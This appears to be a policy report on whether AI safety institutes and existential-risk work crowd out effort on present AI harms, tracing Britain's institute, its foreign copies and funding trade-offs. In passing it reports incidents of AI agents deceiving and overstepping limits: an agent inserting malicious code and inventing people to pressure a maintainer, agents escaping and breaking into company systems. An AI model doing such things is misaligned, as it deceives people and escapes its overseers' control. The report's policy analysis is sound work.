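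Congress's record gives the critics little support. Grunewald listed bills on privacy, workers' rights, election interference, deepfakes and transparency that members introduced between June and November 2023, just after the first warnings. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so the list is weak evidence that Congress had time for these issues. The Take It Down Act is better evidence, because Congress passed it and Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them.

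California legislators passed laws on both catastrophic risks and present harms in the same session. In the autumn of 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. SB 53 counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage, so even this law mostly covers disasters that humanity would survive.

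Newsom also vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. That was a clear loss for work on a present harm, and it came within weeks of the success of SB 53, a victory for people worried about catastrophe. But the legislature had found time to pass both bills. Newsom objected that SB 7 was too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless tools, an objection that didn't depend on any concern about superintelligence.

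### The European Union

The European Union comes closer to what the critics predicted. Its AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses, such as software that selects job applicants or decides who gets benefits. Duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay them while leaving the duties on frontier developers in place. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

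On this schedule, a company that builds a frontier model has to assess its dangers more than two years before an employer has to meet the rules on biased hiring software. The Commission sought the delay because the technical standards that companies needed were late and it wanted to reduce the cost of regulation, not because of concern about extinction. There was also far more pressure to delay the high-risk rules, which affect thousands of companies across the economy, than the strictest model rules, which affect a handful. Some rules on present harms took effect first. Bans on practices such as social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour, have applied since February 2025.

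The details of the act's rules for models may be a better example of crowding out. The act defines the "systemic risks" of the most capable models broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights. But the code of practice that tells developers how to comply lists four risks that they must always assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and discrimination is not one of them. The narrow idea of safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe therefore has some practical effect, even though the law is broader.

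### Foundations

Private donors can change direction faster than governments. Grunewald listed grants that the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of work on AI ethics, made to the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People. The grants cover different numbers of years, so the table gives annual amounts for those he could compare.

| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
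|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over five years ($0.11 million a year) | $1.33 million over three years ($0.44 million a year) |
| Ford to DAIR | $1 million over three years ($0.33 million a year) | $1.1 million over two years ($0.55 million a year) |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.2 million over two years ($0.10 million a year) | $0.35 million over two years ($0.18 million a year) |

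All three rates rose, and MacArthur also gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.5 million in 2023. But Grunewald found no new grant to follow the $1 million MacArthur gave DAIR in 2021. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have chosen some of the 2023 recipients before the warnings began. The three groups are also among the best known in their field, and a shortage of money would probably affect lesser-known groups first.

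Funders later pledged larger sums. On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms, but they gave no timetable. In October 2025 a group of ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security. The Ford and MacArthur foundations belonged to both groups, so the two pledges may include some of the same money, and not all pledged money has necessarily been granted. Even so, funding for work on present harms grew in the years when critics feared it would disappear.

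Research on present harms could grow partly because it and existential risk research had different donors. If Open Philanthropy had not spent its money on AI safety, it probably would not have given that money to DAIR. UKRI funds both kinds of research from one AI budget, so it is more likely to fund one at the expense of the other, but its published strategy does not divide the money between them.

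## How far Britain's safety institute was copied abroad

Within a year of the Bletchley summit, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union all had a public body that tested advanced AI models or planned to. Araujo and colleagues compared the seven in October 2024 and thought this was perhaps the first time several governments had adopted similar institutions to govern AI. They added that people usually credit Britain with the idea.

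Most governments that followed Britain in setting up an AI safety institute copied the name and some of the tasks. None has matched the British institute's budget so far, and the dangers the institutes covered varied from country to country.

### What other governments took from Britain

The British, American and Japanese institutes were the most alike. All three were technical bodies that built their work around evaluations. Araujo and colleagues say the process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced all three. This is more an informed judgment than a finding, because they set out to describe the institutes and did not examine why governments founded them.

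Even these three institutes did different work. By October 2024, only Britain's had published substantial evaluations. The American institute had drafted guidance on how developers could prevent misuse of their models. Japan's institute planned to survey evaluation methods and write standards, partly to help Japanese businesses.

An entry in the OECD's policy database, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), describes the UK institute as the model for bodies in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. It gives no evidence for this, and it dates the UK institute's renaming a month too early. The description fits Singapore and France poorly. Singapore made a research centre it had funded since 2022 its safety institute, and France, which put more emphasis on innovation, linked several existing state bodies.

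The table covers the main bodies outside Britain. Most of the early budget figures come from Araujo and colleagues. A dash means the figure is missing.

| Place | Start | Money and staff | Main tasks | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million a year; about a dozen staff in 2024 | Model tests, voluntary standards | In the first plans; since 2025 mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks |
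| European Union | Early 2024 | €46.5 million to set up | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | Yes, across the whole AI market |
| Japan | February 2024 | Unclear in 2024 | Surveys, evaluation methods, standards | Yes; its evaluation guide covers fairness and privacy |
| Singapore | May 2024 | $37 million in 2022 | Research, tests of complete AI systems | Yes, such as fraud and leaks of sensitive data |
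| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Research, evaluations | Yes, such as bias against dialects |
| South Korea | November 2024 | $7.2 million over four years for research on synthetic media | Evaluations, research | Yes, such as synthetic media |
| India | January 2025 | — | Research by universities and other partners | Yes, such as bias and deepfakes |
| France | January 2025 | Unclear in 2024 | Evaluations by existing state bodies | Indirectly, by helping regulators |
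| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million | Tests, advice to government | Yes, including harm from AI in use |
| Kenya | In the Network since November 2024 | — | Joint tests, including in Swahili | Yes, through the joint tests |
| Germany | June 2026 | Proposals of €60–75 million a year | Evaluations, advice to government | Undecided |

The American and Canadian institutes' annual budgets together come to about a fifth of the £66 million that Britain spends. The two countries could be free-riding on Britain's work, or their institutes could simply be new and have little support from finance ministries. A small budget also limits which of the British institute's tasks another institute can copy.

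The column on present harms is evidence against the fear that countries copying Britain's institute would also adopt a narrow agenda. In 2025, the year Britain removed bias from its institute's remit, Canada's research programme chose to fund work on bias against speakers of English dialects and on fake evidence in court. India's institute never had a narrow agenda. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that Indian experts were focused mostly on health, education and agriculture, and suggested that a second wave of institutes might suit developing countries better if it dealt with AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

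The countries that first followed Britain may also have copied a broader institute than today's, since its remit still included bias in 2023 and 2024. Only the United States clearly narrowed its institute afterwards, and it had its own reasons.

A remit is only a promise, however. An institute may list fairness among its subjects and spend nearly all its money on hacking tests.

Reports of newer institutes also need checking. In August 2026 CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China had established institutes since 2024. Germany's exists but is very new. China's is a different kind of body. Araujo and colleagues found a Chinese AI Safety Network with weak links to the government, and the association that China presented abroad in 2025 also brings together existing universities and laboratories. CEPA gives no founding date, budget or task for the institutes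 in Brazil and Israel, so there is too little evidence in its report to count them as copies of Britain's.

### The Network

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union promised to develop AI safety institutes and connect them. The resulting international network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only member that had not made the promise in Seoul. Germany and Italy had made it but did not join as countries.

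For the Network's first joint funding, members and private donors promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic media, such as deepfakes used for fraud or sexual abuse. These harms already exist, whereas some critics had expected the institutes to focus only on superintelligence.

Membership of the Network did not require a working institute. In May 2026, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the Australian institute as "currently being established". Counting members when the Network was founded in November 2024 would therefore have exaggerated how far the British model had spread.

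In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* tied the change to the pace of AI development and said that public trust would help people adopt AI. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The Trump administration had removed the same word from the name of the US institute six months earlier, and a neutral title probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network.

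The new name also describes what the members can agree on. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which UK AISI published in February 2026, they agree that testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, publish enough for others to repeat it, report how uncertain the result is, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures. The members hadn't agreed on how much to reveal about dangerous capabilities, or on whether every test should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could hurt someone.

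The institutes met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance, which is for outside organisations that test AI models. It covers how to choose a benchmark suited to a test's purpose, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities, keep records and find errors. The UK institute has found that a model's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power, so two institutes can test the same model honestly and publish different results.

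Britain coordinates the Network, and the guidance is the Network's first product. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), however, the guidance builds above all on a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that houses the US institute.

Smaller members also contributed papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a complete AI system instead of only the model inside it. This matters a great deal for present harms because whether a hiring program discriminates depends on the employer's settings and data as well as on the model. Canada's institute argued for openness about test methods, except for details that would help people misuse a model. France's institute suggested that evaluators with little money start with quick tests and test more thoroughly only where those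 find something.

The guidance does not specify which harms a government should measure, so an institute could apply it to hacking or to biased loan decisions. The Network has therefore spread testing methods more than research priorities, although its next guidance will emphasize AI agents, which the largest institutes already concentrate on.

### What the partners added

UK AISI says its Alignment Project had chosen its first 60 projects by February 2026, seven months after it began. New partners had raised its funding from just over £15 million to £27 million, with OpenAI giving £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase. The total combines contributions from governments, companies and foundations, so it doesn't show how much foreign states added.

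£12 million in seven months is a good result for a fund of this kind, but it is weaker evidence of international influence, because companies such as OpenAI already paid for their own alignment research.

Britain's most useful contribution to other institutes may be software. In April 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, a free program for building and running evaluations of language models. The institute later added dozens of ready-made tests, as well as tools for confining AI agents during a test. In June 2026 it added parts of the software its own researchers use.

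If a foreign institute's published test runs on Inspect, Britain's free testing software, its staff took something specific from Britain, which is better evidence of copying than a minister's praise. Someone could go through every institute's reports and count how many institutes used Inspect, how many used another tool, and how many had published no tests. The count would be imperfect, because companies and universities also use Inspect and an institute might have picked it up from them.

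Institutes have worked together on joint tests. In late 2024, Britain and the United States tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Members of the Network then tested models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, for problems such as breaches of privacy and help with crime. In July 2025 they published a joint test of AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on cybersecurity. These exercises covered present harms partly because a partner other than Britain wanted them to.

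The two agreements of 2026 contain less. Britain and Australia signed theirs in Canberra on 25 May. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the two institutes will share information and research and may exchange staff. Britain and Germany followed on 30 June with a joint statement in which they promise to share practice on evaluations, align research priorities and exchange expertise. The full text is in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. Neither announcement mentions new funding.

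Each agreement came after the partner had decided to have an institute, so neither can have caused that decision. The same is true of Britain's agreements with the United States and Canada in 2024. The agreements may still affect what the new institutes do, especially if staff move between them.

Other countries also make agreements without Britain. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* reported in July 2026 that France and Germany would cooperate more closely on AI safety and development.

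### The United States leaves and comes back

The American institute is the hardest to attribute to British influence. The two governments announced their institutes in the same week of November 2023, so the Americans had no British results to learn from. At most, they could have copied Britain's plan and followed the example of its taskforce, which was about six months old.

The British and American institutes were quick to cooperate. In April 2024 they agreed to develop tests together, run at least one joint exercise and look into exchanging staff, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said the partnership would cover the "full spectrum of risks", including risks to both society and national security.

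In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticised the use of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. It directed the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to examine foreign models for hidden backdoors, and to be the industry's main contact in government. The centre, which had begun as a partner for foreign governments, was also to guard against their "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

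Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months before, but London is at least as likely to have followed Washington as the other way round. The British change came less than four weeks after Trump took office, and in the same week that both governments declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. British ministers had good reason to adapt to an administration that disliked talk of safety.

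In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the administration had "scrambled an all-of-government effort" to test the model before any wider release, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). He also raised the idea of approving AI models the way the government approves medicines.

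The steps that followed were milder. In May, the Miami Herald reported, the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. On 2 June Trump signed an order under which companies may give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days. An earlier draft had said 90 days, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes the delay and the softer text partly to opposition from technology executives. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published the framework in September.

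On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The vice president praised it as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Early in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance. This arrangement relies mainly on companies checking themselves, whereas in Britain government scientists check them.

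Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, cites two people who said the centre had kept testing frontier models since the Biden years, so calling these events a return to testing is slightly misleading. The president's interest did return, but the centre gained little from it. The White House removed a new director after four days. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre had tested Mythos but had little say in the government's decision to block it and a related model that month.

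By November the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent leader. ABC News found that its staff had begun to report informally to the White House. This worried people who want the centre's findings to be independent, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

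Events explain this revival much better than Britain's example does. Hassett spoke about Mythos, the order came within two months of that model's announcement, and the accord followed a summer of incidents. Officials did not mention the UK institute in any of these explanations.

Britain's example matters more to Americans who want a stronger centre. Transformer points out that the UK institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. In documents published with their newest models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit British testers with finding several weaknesses and the American centre with none. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer it would be good for the United States "to be able to do stuff that UK AISI does". Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI safety research, so the comparison comes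 from people who already favoured such testing.

A draft bill would authorise $100 million for CAISI, the American centre, but nobody had introduced it by July. A separate bill, which a House committee took up in June, is capped at $20 million by a limit on new spending. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish research again. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presented this as a way to keep America's competitive edge.

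British and American scientists have kept working together even though politicians changed the names and missions of their organisations. In late July, about a month after officials told the American centre to stop publishing, the UK institute released the two bodies' joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It found that Kimi trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

### Germany's institute

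Germany is the clearest recent example of a government drawing on the British institute. On 8 June 2026, its National Security Council decided to found an AI Safety and Security Institute. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, say the plan draws inspiration from bodies such as the UK institute. The German institute will evaluate frontier models and advise the government but will have no power to regulate.

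The German digital industry association, Bitkom (2026), asked the government to follow the British model as closely as possible. It proposed at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, with salaries high enough to compete for leading scientists. Another proposal was for €60 million a year. If the government agrees to either sum, Germany will be the first country to copy Britain's budget as well as its tasks. Bitkom welcomed the council's decision because Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France, an argument based more on keeping up with rivals than on what their tests had found.

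Germany promised in Seoul in May 2024 to support AI safety institutes, but took more than two years to found one. The entry "AI Security Institute" in the German parliament's lobby register shows that a German centre that studies AI risks had been lobbying for an institute "on the international model" since March 2025. By June 2026, the AI model Mythos had changed the situation. Wählisch (2026) recalls in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the idea gained wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against German banks.

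The government formally launched the institute on 31 August, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The company news site Fame Systems reports that the digital ministry cited recent safety incidents and increasingly concrete risks from loss of control. The announcement listed Britain as a partner in technical exchanges, alongside France and the EU's AI Office.

Unlike the British institute, the German body has so far been housed in agencies that can enforce rules. It began as a "nucleus" of staff at two existing agencies, the cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency. Pralle and colleagues fear that AI companies will hesitate to share unreleased models with people who work next to a regulator. They suggest a state-owned company, which could pay more than the civil service and be separate from enforcement.

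Germans also disagree about whether the institute should cover present harms. Bitkom wants it to study frontier threats to national security and leave data protection, labour law and ethics to the authorities that already handle them. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics, and the use of AI in jobs, health care and policing. The government has said that the institute's scope will grow in a second phase, but not by how much. Both sides can use the UK institute as a precedent, depending on whether they cite its 2023 or 2025 remit.

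Wählisch wants Germany to learn from Britain's mistakes as well. In the incident the UK institute disclosed in August, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute wasn't actively watching the agent. A country that copies the British tests without better controls will run the same risk.

### Whether Britain or events made the difference

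ChatGPT reached all these countries at about the same time, and so did news of Mythos and of the agents that escaped in the summer of 2026. The ministers in Ottawa and Seoul who founded similar institutes soon after Bletchley may have been responding to the same shock as ministers in London, rather than copying them.

The dates of the announcements help to separate the two explanations. In 2024, governments tended to announce their institutes around summits, whereas reactions to a new AI model should come soon after its release. Singapore named its institute in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. Canada opened one that November, eight days before the Network's first meeting, and South Korea did so less than a week after the meeting. France followed in January 2025, ten days before it hosted the Paris summit. ChatGPT had been out for more than two years by then, so its release can't explain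 such precise timing. Britain started the series of summits, so it deserves some credit for the dates.

Still, governments may announce an institute some time after deciding to create it. Canada had promised the money in April 2024, and its ministers may have timed the opening for when other governments were watching. India's case is more ambiguous, because it announced its institute just before the Paris summit, which it co-chaired, but also three days after a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had caused a crash in technology shares.

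The pattern changed in 2026. Germany acted two months after Mythos and more than two years after its promise in Seoul, and the American measures also followed particular models and incidents. Governments set up a burst of new institutes in 2024, did less in 2025, and made a few decisions in 2026 after a scare. This sequence would fit a simple account in which summits encouraged the governments that were already willing, and the others waited until something alarmed them.

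The form of the institutes is better evidence of Britain's influence than their timing. A shock gives a government a reason to act on AI but doesn't determine what it does. Ministers could have given the job to the police, the intelligence services or a regulator, and some did. Several chose a technical office with no power to punish anyone and called it an AI safety institute, which is hard to explain unless they were looking at one another's choices.

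A researcher could trace influence by comparing each institute's founding document with the British and American ones, looking for shared definitions, lists of risks and whole phrases. The known examples of borrowing point to the United States at least as much as to Britain. The Network's guidance builds on NIST's work, and Japan matched its AI guidelines for business to an earlier NIST framework. Other countries may have taken the idea of an institute from Britain and much of the documentation from the United States.

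Officials' own accounts are easy to collect but unreliable. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* says that the two countries' cooperation "builds on the Bletchley Declaration", but diplomats write such sentences as a courtesy. Lobbyists praise the UK institute for a different reason, since a well-funded British example helps them ask for money at home. Memos that civil servants wrote before a decision would be better evidence, particularly if they compared several foreign models and explained why they preferred one.

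Researchers could also study governments that did not found an institute. Italy made the same promise in Seoul as Germany, and its government had access to the same news, but it was not among the Network's members in July 2026. Researchers could compare all the countries that signed the Bletchley declaration to see whether those whose officials had worked closely with the UK institute were more likely to found one, after allowing for wealth and the size of their AI industry. With fewer than thirty countries, this comparison could detect only a large effect.

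Britain's part in the shock itself would complicate even a perfect study. CEPA reports that the UK institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Mythos to judge its safety. Within a week it had published an evaluation warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the institute's tests of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drew attention around the world. German ministers alarmed by Mythos in the spring of 2026 could read a government's independent test as well as Anthropic's account of its own product, but only they can say how much the test mattered to them.

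## The choices a government faces

Germany has not yet decided how wide its new institute's remit will be, and British politicians are arguing over whether AI testers should have legal powers. Most governments that take up AI safety will have to make these choices and a few others. They affect how much work a country does on present harms at home, and some also affect what other countries do.

### A broad or a narrow remit

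An institute with a narrow remit can hire people who know one subject very well, and only government is suited to some subjects. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A university can test hiring software for bias, but it lacks access to the classified files against which a model's advice on weapons could be checked.

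A remit focused on future models or catastrophic risks can leave out AI that is already in use. In October 2025 a witness told the UK Parliament that the government had described the scope of its promised AI bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to do little about recent systems such as ChatGPT. Plans for private auditing have a similar gap. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses licensed expert bodies that would check AI systems, and finds that their supporters mainly want them to look for catastrophic risks in frontier models. The paper argues that these bodies should also be able to check AI in use, including at companies that buy AI but don't develop it.

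A broad remit formally covers both existential risk and present harms, but the two still compete within the institute, where a director has to choose between a hacking test and a fairness test. A broad remit does have one scientific advantage. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: both appear in their training data. Researchers allowed to study only bomb-making instructions could miss a remedy that works for both.

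A narrow remit is easiest to defend where another body has both the duty and the money to deal with the rest.

### One body or two

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator. It found that many British regulators deal with some AI harms but none coordinates the work, so some people are harmed and get no redress. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the proposed regulator as a single independent body that would hear concerns about AI, oversee companies, write codes of practice and impose sanctions. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by the deadline for a reply.

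Existing regulators had been less enthusiastic about a dedicated AI regulator when they spoke to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which no developed country would leave without their own regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom asked whether AI might instead be a general-purpose technology, whose effects governments usually regulate sector by sector. He wanted any coordinating body to hand Ofcom the cases within its expertise. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the equality commission said the government should first fund the existing regulators properly. Both had an interest in keeping their work, but Stephenson also had a practical point, because a live facial recognition camera and a general-purpose chatbot need different kinds of scrutiny.

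A single body for existential risk and present harms gives people harmed by AI one place to complain, and its investigators can share what they learn. But it also puts everyone under one director, who may move the discrimination team to other work if AI agents escape from a laboratory. Separate bodies prevent that, but a finance minister can underfund the smaller one without many people noticing, and neither may take on a case that involves both kinds of risk.

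### "Safety" or "security"

People disagree about what Britain changed when it renamed its institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the new name removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and made it harder for affected people to challenge its work. The OECD's database entry on the AI Security Institute instead describes the name as reflecting a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. The first reading fits the facts better because the institute dropped bias from its scope at the same time, though ministers could have done that under the old name too.

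Calling an institute a "security" institute helps it win allies in defence and interior ministries and gives it some protection from politicians who associate "safety" with censorship or slow growth. But the name also makes secrecy easier to justify, and specialists in discrimination may not think of applying for jobs there. A government that wants the political protection could use the security label and still include work on discrimination in the institute's remit.

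### Open publication or privileged access

Testers who depend on companies' goodwill risk losing access when they publish, but if they publish little, other governments have less reason to believe them. Thurnherr adds two benefits of sharing standards that companies might welcome or at least accept. Developers would face fewer conflicting demands from different institutes and have less reason to move to the country with the loosest requirements.

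Some secrecy also keeps tests useful. If a test's questions end up in a model's training data, the model may score well by remembering the answers. In a paper that UK AISI summarises, Canada's institute supports openness but would withhold sensitive test data, partly to avoid such contamination.

There is a danger that companies will decide what the public learns about AI safety. On 30 November 2026 the MP Liam Byrne told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Testers could reduce disputes over redactions by agreeing with a company, before they start, on what they will publish and when.

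This trade-off is much milder for many present harms. Once employers are using a hiring program, for example, anyone can test it by sending it a thousand CVs and publish the results without asking the developer.

### Leading early or waiting

A country that starts safety research early has trained staff to call on later. Burnham credited Rishi Sunak with founding the UK institute and called it "a global asset". He quoted a letter in which the institute said it believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He then proposed four principles to discuss during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. A government without its own testers could have proposed the same principles,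 but would have found it harder to judge whether a developer met them.

A country that moves early also bears the consequences of its mistakes. Thurnherr warns that an institute may find a strategy hard to correct once it has shared it with several partners. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a debate over whether Britain should create a regulator for frontier AI soon or delay it because the science and standards are still young.

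Waiting makes more sense for laws than for research. A government can close a team of ten testers within a year if the work proves useless, whereas a badly written law may last for decades. Even a government that waits for others' results needs a few people who can understand them. France's institute advises evaluators to ask which decision a test will inform, who will make that decision, and which results would change it. If nobody in the ministry can answer, it may be too early to pay for the test.

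### Research alone or research with legal powers

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the UK institute's research but listed ten gaps in Britain's controls on AI. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that testers will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when public testers and a company disagree about safety. The missing powers include those to demand access and to stop a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar case in July. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm.

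Legal powers achieve little without staff to use them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an American framework that would make government testing before release compulsory. The testers could not block a model, and if they missed a deadline the developer could release it anyway. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on the agency's capacity to finish tests on time. Settling definitions also takes time. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

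Britain has been slow to regulate AI. According to Rough, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in 2024 but had not introduced them by October 2026. Ministers had gained powers to regulate AI safety, particularly illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. That October, they proposed a clause for a cybersecurity bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected to how much discretion the clause would give ministers.

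Enforcing such a clause could be difficult, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Present harms are often easier to address by law, because the employer or hospital that uses a harmful program is usually in the country. But none of the three regulators who spoke to the human rights committee could block a new AI product from entering the market.

### A marginal comparison

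A government also has to decide where its next pound should go. The sum below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a pound spent on safety research is worth 1 and a pound spent on reducing present harms is worth 1.2. Let *r* be the foreign safety spending that each extra pound of safety spending at home brings about, valued the same as home spending. If other countries free-ride, *r* is negative. Let *s* be the share of the safety work that also helps reduce present harms. An incident-reporting system might have an *s* close to 1, and a test of whether a model can help with pathogens might have an *s* close to 0.

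The safety pound is then worth 1, plus *r* from abroad, plus 1.2 × *s* from its help with present harms. It is the better use of the money when this total is more than 1.2, or

1 + *r* > 1.2 × (1 − *s*).

If safety work does nothing for present harms, *r* must exceed 0.2, so each pound the government spends must lead other countries to spend more than 20 pence. If 30 percent of the work serves both purposes, *r* need only exceed −0.16, so other countries could cut their own research by up to 16 pence per pound without changing the answer. In the earlier two-country example, the follower cut 50 pence for each extra pound the leader spent, so *r* was −0.5. At that value, *s* must exceed about 0.58, so more than about 58 percent of the safety work would also have to help with present harms.

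Much of the debate is about the values of *r* and *s*. Hillebrandt's hope of a race to the top depends on *r* being positive, whereas the free-riding argument holds that it is negative. Brauner and Chan think *s* is large because the two kinds of risk have common causes. Richards and colleagues think it is small when safety work means rules for a superintelligence, which may not help victims of fraud.

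The relative values depend on how likely extinction is, and disagreement about that can outweigh everything else in the sum. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate might value a pound spent on present harms at 0.1 instead of 1.2. Safety research would then be the better choice even if *s* were 0 and other countries cut 50 pence for every pound. Someone who thinks the danger is almost imaginary might put the figure at 10. With *r* at 0, more than 90 percent of the safety work would then have to address present harms for safety research to be the better choice. A better study of what foreign governments do would not settle a disagreement this large.

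The sum assumes that the two kinds of work compete for the same money, but critics and defenders of existential-risk talk disagree about whether they do. If the safety money would otherwise have bought a weather supercomputer, the supercomputer is the right comparison. The values in the sum also change as spending grows, because researchers usually learn more from the first test of a neglected danger than from the fiftieth. A government would normally fund both kinds of work until the last pound spent on each did about the same good.

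The sum also overstates the benefit of leading, because it counts foreign safety spending as pure gain. If another country takes that money from its own work on present harms, and present harms matter as much there, it gives up 1.2 to get 1 plus 1.2 × *s*. The switch does harm overall unless *s* exceeds about 0.17. A leader that persuades other countries to fund safety research could displace their work on present harms in the same way.

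Nobody has measured *r* or *s*, and an average can hide how uncertain they are. Suppose *s* is 0.2, and *r* is equally likely to be −0.5 or +0.5. The safety pound is worth 1.24 on average, slightly more than the alternative, but its actual value will be either 0.74 or 1.74. A government could start with a small programme and watch how its partners respond.

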